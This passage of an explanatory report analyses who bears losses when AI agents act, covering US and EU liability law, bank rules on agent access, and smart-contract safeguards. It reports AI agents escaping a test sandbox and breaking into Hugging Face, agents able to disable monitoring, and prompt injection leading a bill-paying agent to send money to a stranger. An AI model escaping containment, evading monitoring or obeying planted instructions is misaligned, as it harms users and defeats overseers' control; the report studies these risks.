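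The June draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Users would have a right to appoint such agents, and platforms would have to provide an interface for the agents on fair terms. Providers of agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so hobbyists would apparently have to register too.

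The draft bans self-dealing and requires the software to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and to give the user its records on request. The software may pass its authority to another company's software only with the user's specific permission. Providers could not use their terms of service to remove these duties.

The bill therefore covers scope and evidence fairly thoroughly, but responsibility for losses much less so. Providers must take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, but the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form a "pattern or practice", so one disastrous order might not qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an authenticated agent acts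 without authorisation. The bill also does not address software that controls the user's own browser, as Comet's Assistant does, because it assumes that AI agents will use a separate entrance.

### When nobody ordered the act

In Amazon's case, a customer had asked for the shopping, but no customer was involved in the attack that OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered it. OpenAI said that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an outside investigation found that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

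If, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned, an AI agent is a tool and only a person can access a computer, then only OpenAI, which was running the agents itself, could have accessed Hugging Face's systems. But the CFAA requires intentional access, which is hard to establish if no employee wanted the agents to enter those systems. Nobody may have committed the offence, then, even though the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

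Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thought consumer protection law and state tort law could fill some of the gap, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

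Civil claims often depend on whether someone should have prevented a harm, so they can succeed even if nobody intended it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took this approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports two main claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. California's courts have held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. The second claim is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety.

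*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is a stronger basis for liability than OpenAI's ownership of the agents alone, but some of his evidence doesn't fully support it. Boone describes an OpenAI report from October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and another from November that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports came after the July break-in, so they support the claim of a continuing danger better than the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

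OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. This defence could help OpenAI show its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also suggests the risk was well known. The court has not yet decided any of this. Bonta wants an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, but neither would by itself compensate Hugging Face.

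### Blocking the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm alleged against them. In effect, the legislature made Rivers's answer to Air Canada a general rule and extended it to developers and modifiers as well as users.

The statute does not make those defendants liable. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Courts may find it hard to separate the last argument from the forbidden defence that the agent decided by itself, because a defendant could use the same evidence to argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected the agent to act as it did. Erratic behaviour would then help the defendant, as Chesterman feared with agency law, unless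 the court treats releasing such unpredictable software as careless in itself.

Roll Call reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes. Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls is sensible, but recklessness is a demanding standard. A company that was merely careless would not be liable under such a rule, and the victim would have to rely on other law.

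The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their own later updates, and they cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability.

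Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very difficult with an AI system. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

The directive, however, covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data that is not for professional use. Someone whose AI agent permanently deleted their family photographs could have a claim, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not, because only individuals can seek compensation. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as money an AI agent spends on the wrong holiday or sends to the wrong account.

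## Who bears the loss when an AI agent uses a bank account

When money leaves an American's personal account without permission, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) divides the loss between the customer and the bank. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which covers debit-card payments, cash withdrawals and most online transfers. It does not cover wire transfers or business accounts, where customers usually have less protection.

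### Regulation E

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The main exception is for a person the customer gave a card, password or other means of access. That person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended.

The regulator's official commentary applies the exception to family members and co-workers who exceed their authority. If a customer lends a cousin a debit card to withdraw $40 and the cousin takes $400, the customer bears the whole loss. The exception does not cover someone who obtained the card or password by robbery or fraud.

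For unauthorised transfers, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report the problem.

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or password is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have stopped |

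Carelessness does not raise these limits, so a customer who writes a PIN on the card has the same protection as one who memorises it. The bank must investigate a reported error, and it has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer.

### Whether the exception covers an AI agent

A customer who wants an AI agent to pay bills may give it an online banking password. The loss from a bad payment then depends on who, in law, started the transfer:

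- If the customer started it and the agent was only a tool, the transfer is authorised and the customer bears the loss.
- If the agent's provider started it, the exception probably applies, because the customer gave the provider the password. The customer again bears the loss.
- If an attacker started it, the customer never gave that person access. The transfer is unauthorised, and the limits in the table apply.

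Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent cannot be the person who received the password. That may not help the customer much, because a court could decide that the customer had made the transfer. It could do so by applying the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit, which called Perplexity's Assistant a tool and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's site.

The customer's position is strongest if a thief steals the password from the provider and logs in directly. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker never accesses the account directly. A bank could compare the agent to a cousin who had permission to use the card and fell for a swindler's story. The customer could reply that the agent, once hijacked, is the attacker's tool. This seems a fair reply to a bank that relies on the tool theory, but Regulation E does not settle the point.

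The customer is more likely to bear the loss when an agent makes an ordinary mistake. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, describes an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The customer would find it harder to dispute the charge if the family ate the nuggets, because Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised only if the customer received no benefit from it. Lande also asks whether a customer could claim that someone had fraudulently induced them to give the agent their card details.

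*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that, under Regulation E, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer. The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, is less certain. Its white paper discusses possible gaps in the EFTA but does not call for immediate new regulation, according to Loyd's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments, and the Future*. Lawyers expect litigation over the question, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

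The agent's provider, rather than the bank, may sometimes owe the customer a refund. Regulation E places most of a bank's duties on a company that issues its own means of access to someone's bank account without an agreement with the bank. A provider that only stores an existing password has probably not issued a means of access, but one that gives customers a new payment credential might have.

### A $1,200 payment

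Suppose a customer has given an AI agent her banking password so that it can pay her bills. On Monday the agent follows an instruction planted in an email and sends $1,200 to a stranger. She notices on Tuesday and tells the bank at once. The payment is an ordinary electronic transfer from a personal account, and nobody can recover the money from the stranger.

| | If the transfer is unauthorised | If it is authorised |
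|---|---|---|
| The customer loses | At most $50 | $1,200 |
| The bank loses | At least $1,150 | Nothing |
| What her report achieves | She gets at least $1,150 back | The bank can no longer treat the agent's later transfers as authorised |

Classifying the transfer as unauthorised therefore saves her at least $1,150. If it was the only transfer, she could wait until the following Tuesday to report it and still lose only $50, because the higher limit applies to further transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. With the same delay, she would lose $350 if the agent had sent another $300 on the Friday. If it had sent another $1,200, she would lose $500, which is the higher limit.

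Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, however late the cardholder reports it. The cardholder can also withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, whereas a debit customer's money has already gone. But use by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorised, and under the official commentary the customer is again responsible for a family member who overspends. Paying by credit card would therefore help this customer during the dispute but would not settle whether she had authorised the payment.

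Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that never arrive or differ from what the seller agreed to supply. This would not help the family whose agent booked the wrong weekend, because the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

### From blocking agents to assigning losses

Meta released its AI assistant, Muse, in September 2026, and within weeks several banks announced restrictions. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give some services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready, and warned of thousands of "rogue agents".

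Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers on cases where customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved. The brokerage Charles Schwab also refuses to let outside agents move money, and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

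Banks have difficulty blocking an agent that logs in with the customer's password and uses the website as a person would. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks found agents inside customers' accounts, some attempting transactions against bank policy. In November, several banks changed their terms to specify who bears the loss if an agent gets in anyway.

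Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement that cautions customers against using outside AI agents. If a customer gives one access, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The same applies if the password later leaks. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions. The section does not apply to Citi's own AI tools.

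PNC and Citizens made similar changes, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises them mildly: requests from an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The section itself seems firmer, as Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as deeming such requests "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

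Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* describes a more limited version that starts in January 2027. Customers may use AI agents only through a connection method that Truist has approved, and it has not yet approved any. If a customer uses an agent anyway, the bank may treat the agent's instructions as authorised, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes the password or withdraws permission.

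These terms extend an older rule about people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which predates the AI section, already made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank gave each delegate a separate login and let the customer grant permission either to view an account or to make transactions. These limits don't apply to an AI agent that uses the customer's own password.

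### Whether a contract can remove the protection

The EFTA forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, although a bank may offer more protection than the law requires. Under Regulation E, a contract can lower the customer's liability but not raise it. If the $1,200 transfer is unauthorised under the regulation, Citi's terms cannot make it authorised. The terms also cannot remove the bank's duty to investigate a reported error.

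The clause about leaked passwords looks especially weak for personal accounts, because a thief who steals a password from an agent's provider is not someone to whom the customer gave access. Citi includes an exception for applicable law in its sentence about agents that make errors or exceed their authority, but not in its sentence about leaks. The omission should make no legal difference, but a customer who reads the clause may not realise that and so may never file a claim.

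The terms could matter more where the law is unclear. A customer who shared a password despite a plain warning will find it harder to deny having given the provider access. The bank would still have to show that the facts fit the exception, whatever label the contract uses.

PYMNTS (2026) reports in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* that the state is examining whether new bank terms unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers. Pape (2026) notes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance for most of the year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

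The terms are also open to an economic objection, because someone other than the customer could often prevent the loss at lower cost. The customer can refuse to share a password, but cannot repair a faulty agent or secure its provider's servers. The provider can do both, but the bank's contract with the customer places no duty on the provider. The bank could delay an unusual payment to a new recipient, but has less reason to do so if the customer bears the loss.

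PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Banks can reasonably object to paying when an agent breaches instructions they never received. Signed payment mandates could show the bank what the shopper authorised, but a password login does not.

### ChatGPT Wallet and approval of every purchase

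OpenAI requires users to approve each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, which removes most doubt about whether the agent had authority to buy.

If the bill-paying agent had worked this way, the planted instruction would have produced a request for approval instead of a payment. The customer would probably have refused to send $1,200 to a stranger. But if she had approved the request without reading it, her legal position would be worse, because the bank could point to her approval. Approval requests therefore prevent some losses but make the remaining ones easier to assign to the user.

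### British and European rules

In Britain and the European Union, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in Britain, or €50 in the EU, if someone used a lost or stolen card or password. A record that someone used the right password does not necessarily prove the customer authorised the payment.

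Unlike American law, British rules make the customer bear the whole loss in cases of gross negligence. On a disputed £1,200 payment, a British customer might lose £35 or all £1,200, depending partly on whether giving a password to an AI agent counts as grossly negligent. British banks must also reimburse many scam victims who sent the money themselves, but that scheme is designed for cases in which the swindler deceived the customer. It is less clear what happens if the swindler deceived only the software.

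Both systems also offer a regulated alternative to sharing passwords. With the customer's consent, a licensed company can start payments from the customer's account, and the bank generally cannot refuse it access. If an unauthorised payment goes through, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the company if it was at fault. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. An AI agent using this route would be backed by a solvent business, but the customer would still bear the loss from a payment the law treated as authorised.

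### Caution or protection of deposits

American banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%, so a customer who moved $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to the same estimate, paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The actual cost would probably be lower, since customers need to keep some cash for bills, but even a fraction of that sum would give the banks a strong incentive to block agents. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, and Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*,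 notes that several banks tightened their terms while developing their own AI assistants.

The banks' safety concerns may still be sincere. A bank can test its own software, limit what it does and keep complete records, so it has reason to trust that software more than an outsider's. Bank of America's decision to restrict agents until somebody is clearly liable also supports the claim that more autonomy lowers confidence when nobody is responsible. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, although according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), they were examining the banks' liability policies by early December.

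The November terms are weaker evidence about autonomy. Citi's definition of an AI agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous action", so a simple script that pays the rent would fall under the same rule as an agent that chooses where to invest. The rule applies because an outsider's software has access to the account. By assigning responsibility, the terms reassure the bank, but a customer who now expects to lose $1,200 instead of $50 has less reason to rely on an agent.

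Customers do not seem to share the banks' reluctance. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money, though heavy users are the people most likely to trust it. Consumers still want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase.

The banks' motives should become clearer once they approve some outside agents. If they are mainly worried about fraud and liability, they would probably let a well-tested agent with clear limits move a customer's savings to a rival that pays more. If they let such an agent pay bills and buy groceries but not move savings, the $1.6 trillion will be a much better explanation for the restriction than fraud or liability.

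## Smart contracts: authority written in code

A bank can block a login, delay an unusual payment or refund a customer. On a public blockchain, nobody has these powers by default, so any limits have to be in the code before the software acts. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs smart contracts.

### From signature to action

According to Ethereum's developer guide *Transactions*, every action starts with a signed message from an ordinary account. Paying into a smart contract works roughly like this:

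1. The buyer's wallet prepares a message with the contract's address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a limit on the fee, a counter and a data field.
2. The wallet signs the message with the buyer's private key.
3. The network's computers check the signature, the counter and the balance. The counter prevents anyone from submitting the same signed message twice.
4. The contract's code runs. The first four bytes of the data field select one of its functions, and the rest supplies details such as a recipient.
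5. If the code rejects the request, the network discards every change the code has made, though the buyer still pays for the computation.

The network checks only that the key controls the account. It will not enforce any further rule, such as who may release the payment for the blueberries, unless the developers wrote that rule into the contract.

The guide states that a signature proves a transaction "was not sent fraudulently", but this overlooks stolen keys. Even the rightful owner may not know what they are signing, because the data field is a long string of digits that few people can read. Developers call this blind signing. In *The Hidden Journey*, Larkan therefore starts by asking which bytes a wallet passes to the signing algorithm. A newer standard, ERC-7730, lets developers describe their contract's functions so that a wallet can show the tokens and amounts in a plain sentence.

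### The case for code that nobody can change

People who hold money for others can misuse their discretion, as when a company changes its terms or an employee takes a bribe. A smart contract with no owner and no means of changing its code applies the same rules to everyone. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) attributes the appeal of such contracts to their public contents, immutable code and clear rules for execution. Users can inspect the rules instead of trusting a promise. If this argument is right, some software deserves more confidence because nobody can intervene in how it runs.

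A contract of this kind has almost no decision-making autonomy, because its developers have already fixed its response to every input, but it is independent in the sense that nobody can stop it.

| | Unalterable contract | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles how it responds | Its developers, in advance | The model, at the time |
| Does the same situation give the same result? | Yes | Not always |
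| Who can set it in motion | Anyone the code allows, often any stranger | Usually the principal, though planted text can steer it |
| Who can stop it | Nobody | The principal or the provider |

The argument for unalterable code therefore supports putting an AI agent's limits in such code, because an email that manipulates the model cannot change them, but it does not support leaving the agent unsupervised.

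The weak point of smart contracts is that few users can read the code that sets the rules, and experts miss serious flaws in it. If the code can't be changed, its flaws are permanent, while the tools for finding them keep improving. In February, Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could take funds from vulnerable contracts. More capable models have followed.

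Many developers make their contracts replaceable so that they can repair mistakes. Users call a fixed address, which passes each request to code that the developers can swap. This means users again have to trust whoever controls the replacement.

### Token allowances

Most assets on Ethereum other than ether are tokens, which are entries in a smart contract that records who owns how many. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) sets out the functions that most token contracts share. Three of these functions let a program spend someone else's tokens. Suppose a customer with 500 tokens wants to trade on an exchange that runs as a smart contract.

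1. The customer calls the "approve" function and names the exchange as the spender and 100 as the amount. No tokens move.
2. Anyone can call "allowance" to see how much the exchange may still take, which is now 100.
3. The exchange calls "transferFrom" to take 60 tokens. The token contract checks that the allowance and the customer's balance are both at least 60, moves the tokens and reduces the allowance to 40.

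The customer signs only the approval. A basic approval has no expiry date, so the exchange can take the other 40 tokens next year without another signature. The approval also does not restrict who receives the tokens or why. The customer can replace it with a new approval or revoke it by approving zero tokens.

Even lowering an allowance carries a risk. Suppose the customer submits a change to cut an unused allowance from 100 tokens to 50. Transactions usually wait in public before the network processes them, so a dishonest spender can see the change and take 100 tokens first. Once the new allowance takes effect, the spender can take another 50, for a total of 150. Vogelsteller and Buterin recommend that wallets and apps set the allowance to zero before setting a new amount. The customer can then check whether the spender has taken the 100 tokens before approving any more.

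Despite these gaps, allowances are safer than depositing all the tokens with the exchange in advance. Ruaro and colleagues point out that a user can revoke an approval without the exchange's cooperation, even if the exchange has stopped working.

### When an approved contract fails

An attacker who gains control of an approved contract can take no more at any moment than the smaller of the allowance and the customer's balance. If the customer has 500 tokens at the time of the attack, receives 300 more the next day and does not revoke the approval, the attacker can take all 800, provided the allowance was at least 800.

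| Approval | Taken at once | Taken the next day | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, unused | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 tokens, with 60 already spent | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 300 | 800 |

An attacker often does not need to steal a key. Ruaro and colleagues give the example of a lending contract with a carelessly written function that forwards any instruction from any caller. A user has approved the contract to spend 100 tokens but offered to lend only 10. An attacker instructs the lending contract to call "transferFrom" on the user's tokens, and the token contract makes the transfer because the request comes from an approved spender. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, with the lending contract in place of the compiler.

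Thieves have taken more than $65 million this way since 2020. Ruaro and colleagues analysed 424,676 contracts that had received approvals and flagged 32,582 as possibly vulnerable. Their program produced working attacks on 410 of them, with about $3.4 million at risk.

A theft in July 2024 shows how much the size of an approval can matter. LI.FI, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, had added a new part to its contract. According to Revoke.cash, a site for cancelling approvals, this part lacked a safety check that all the others used. LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July* puts the loss at about $11.6 million from 153 wallets, all of which had given unlimited approvals. LI.FI's own tools request exact amounts by default.

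*LI.FI Bridge Hack could have been $24.5M USD!* disputes the claim that only unlimited approvals were vulnerable, and estimates that the attacker could have taken about twice as much. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because although the attacker could presumably exploit an approval of any size, a completed trade uses up an exact approval and leaves nothing to steal.

Unlimited approvals are popular because each new approval requires a fee and an extra step. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examined 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited, while only 1.8% were revocations. All 22 apps tested requested unlimited approval, and only two let users change the amount. Two others displayed the amount the user was about to spend but still prepared an unlimited approval. Three of nine wallets let users change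 the approval amount.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of about 1.5 million cases of people using their approvals, only 0.2% followed the safe pattern of approving what was needed and spending it promptly. They rated 22% of the users of three major tokens as high risk, meaning only that these users had both a balance and an active approval. Most of the approved spenders may have been sound.

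The figures are five years old, but the practice has continued. *WalletProbe* (2025) counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum in the year to April 2025. It also found 29 browser wallet extensions that could fail to warn users about an approval if a site requested it in an unusual form.

Many people are slow to revoke approvals after an attack. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 403 approvals for 30 days after six incidents in *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*. After the incident at Unibot, a trading service, users took about five and a half hours to cancel half of the 44 active approvals in the sample, and almost 21 hours to cancel them all. One wallet's owner bought more of the stolen token twice before cancelling, and an attacker took the new tokens after 60 seconds the first time and 84 seconds the second.

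However, an old approval is not always dangerous. After 30 days, 97 of the 403 accounts still had both an approval and a balance, but the developers had closed the flaw in every case.

### Tools for narrowing authority

Ethereum users can apply least privilege in several ways besides setting a smaller allowance. One is a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that acts only if enough of its owners sign, for example three out of five. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three of the five is about 0.12%. This figure doesn't hold if one trick can fool all the owners, because the thefts are then not independent.

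A time delay makes a contract wait, perhaps for two days, between accepting an important change and carrying it out. This helps if somebody notices the change and can act on it. Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* describes an attack on Unlock, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which is a group that controls shared assets by voting through smart contracts. On 29 November 2026, an attacker passed a proposal to take control of Unlock's main contracts. The rules prevented anyone from carrying it out before 1 December but gave nobody the power to cancel it, so the delay could only give people time to protect their own tokens.

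Ordinary accounts cannot enforce limits, because anyone with the key has full control of the account. ERC-4337, a standard for programmable accounts, replaces the ordinary account with a smart contract that has its own rules for accepting requests. The owner signs a request, and a service called a bundler submits it with others to a shared contract. That contract runs each account's checks before carrying out its request. The drawback is that people have to move their assets to a new account.

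EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in May 2025, lets account owners keep their existing address and sign an authorisation that links it to a contract's code. The code then runs whenever someone calls the account, until the owner changes the link. Kalis (2025) reports in *2025*, a review of the year at Revoke.cash, that this let users revoke many approvals in one transaction.

The same feature creates a serious new risk, because one signature can give a thief's code control of the whole account. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that such code can then take everything without another signature. A user can also sign an authorisation that is valid on several blockchains at once. Qi and colleagues studied more than 150,000 events involving about 26,000 addresses, and found that a few groups of contracts with links to crime accounted for most of the authorisations.

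Programmable accounts also make session keys possible. A session key is a second key with limited powers, which the owner can give to software while keeping the main key private. The owner might register a key that can pay one grocer up to $20 a day for a week. The account's code checks each request against these limits, and the owner can cancel the key early. If a thief steals the key on the first day, they can spend at most about $140, and only at that grocer.

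The details of the rules matter. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a thief can spend two days' caps, $40, in the few minutes around midnight. If the session key may call "approve", it can grant an unlimited allowance without spending anything, so a cap that counts only payments would not stop it. Under EIP-7702, the account's original key keeps its full power, so giving that key to an AI agent would make the limits pointless.

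### The DAO

The DAO, a 2016 investment fund without managers, was the best-known test of the idea that code should be the final authority. It raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, from investors who received tokens and could vote on which projects to fund. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

Investors in The DAO who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share to a new fund. The DAO's contract moved the share, sent the investor a small reward payment and only then reduced the investor's recorded balance. An attacker invested through a contract that responded to the reward payment by requesting another split. Because The DAO had not yet updated the balance, it moved the same share again, and the cycle repeated. If an investor was entitled to 100 ether, thirty repetitions would move 3,000.

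On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a new fund. The code permitted every step. Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter arguing that they had only used a feature of the contract, and a literal reading of the terms gave that argument some support. But it is hard to believe that any investor meant to let one member take everyone else's share.

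Anyone could use the public ledger to reconstruct each call, amount and address, but it did not identify the person behind the address. It also did not show what investors had intended, so it was not enough to settle whether what happened was theft. Evidence of their intentions was on the fund's website, in its documentation and in the investors' own discussions.

The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that transferred The DAO's ether to a new contract, from which investors could claim refunds. A minority rejected the change and continued running the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the proceeds. Code that no single person can alter may therefore still change if enough people agree to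 run something else. The switch saved the investors, but it also brought back the discretion that the contract was supposed to remove.

### Bybit

In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, by contrast, the contract worked as its developers intended. Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a multi-signature wallet made by the company Safe. Several people had to approve each transfer, including Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last.

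Attackers had gained access to a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter Safe's web page. The change affected only a few targets, including Bybit's wallet. When the signers prepared a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, the page displayed the transfer they expected but sent different data to their signing devices. The devices did not display the data in a way that made the difference obvious, and the signers approved the data.

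The transaction they signed replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' code but moved no ether itself. The attackers could then empty the wallet without further signatures. They took about 401,000 ether and some related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion in total. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

Requiring several signatures gave little protection because all the signers relied on the same web page. The attackers needed to alter that page only once, instead of stealing several keys. AP2's trusted surface for approving mandates would have the same weakness if an attacker could alter it.

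The ledger contained proof that the required keys had signed, and anyone who decoded the data could see that the transaction would replace the wallet's code. But it did not record what the signers had seen on their screens. Investigators found that evidence in files saved by the signers' browsers and in a public archive of web pages. Without those copies, it would have been much harder to tell whether the signers had been deceived or had acted dishonestly.

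Public records also made the stolen funds easier to trace than to recover. In April 2025, Zhou reported that about 69% were still traceable but only about 4% had been frozen. Better limits could have helped more than tracing. A one-day delay on any change to the wallet's own code might have given Bybit time to discover the deception. A separate computer that decoded the data before anyone signed would have been a cheaper safeguard.

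### AI agents with crypto wallets

An AI agent can use a crypto wallet without a bank's permission, which makes blockchains attractive to developers whose agents need to pay for things. The principal can give the agent a session key, or use a provider that holds the key and checks spending limits on its own servers. The provider's limits are easier to change than a session key's, but they protect the principal only if the provider's systems work.

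Neither kind of limit prevents bad decisions that stay within the rules. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of a wallet set to earn the highest return, which could choose an investment that creates legal trouble for its owner.

#### Paying with x402

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in 2025 so that software could pay for data and services over the web. It takes its name from an old and little-used web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A typical payment has five steps:

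1. An AI agent requests some data from a website.
2. The site returns the 402 code, along with a price, a token and an address for payment. The token is usually a stablecoin, which is designed to stay worth one dollar.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The site, or a payment service called a facilitator, checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. The site then sends the data.

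In the common version for stablecoins, the signature covers one amount, one recipient and a short period, so it is much narrower than an unlimited approval. But if a wallet allows payments of up to $1 each with no limit on the total, a faulty agent could spend $1,000 in 1,000 requests. Payment is also separate from delivery, so a dishonest site can keep the money and send nothing.

*Hardening x402* (2026) cites an estimate that x402 was handling payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026. It lists known weaknesses, including the reuse of old payments, overcharging, and planted instructions that lead an agent to pay a fraudster. Payment requests can also reveal private information, such as a customer's name or email address, because they give the site and the facilitator a web address and a description in plain text before the payment settles. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment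 Protocol* (2026) concludes that x402 is "not yet fully secure by construction".

#### Finding a trustworthy agent

A payment system does not help an AI agent decide whom to pay. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, its model or software version, its wallet's authority, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides part of this through three public registries. One lists agents and links to descriptions of their services, another collects customer ratings, and the third is for independent checks of their work.

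*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but most were placeholders. Nobody had confirmed a working version of the registry for independent checks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
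| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing suspected fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of a fake rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

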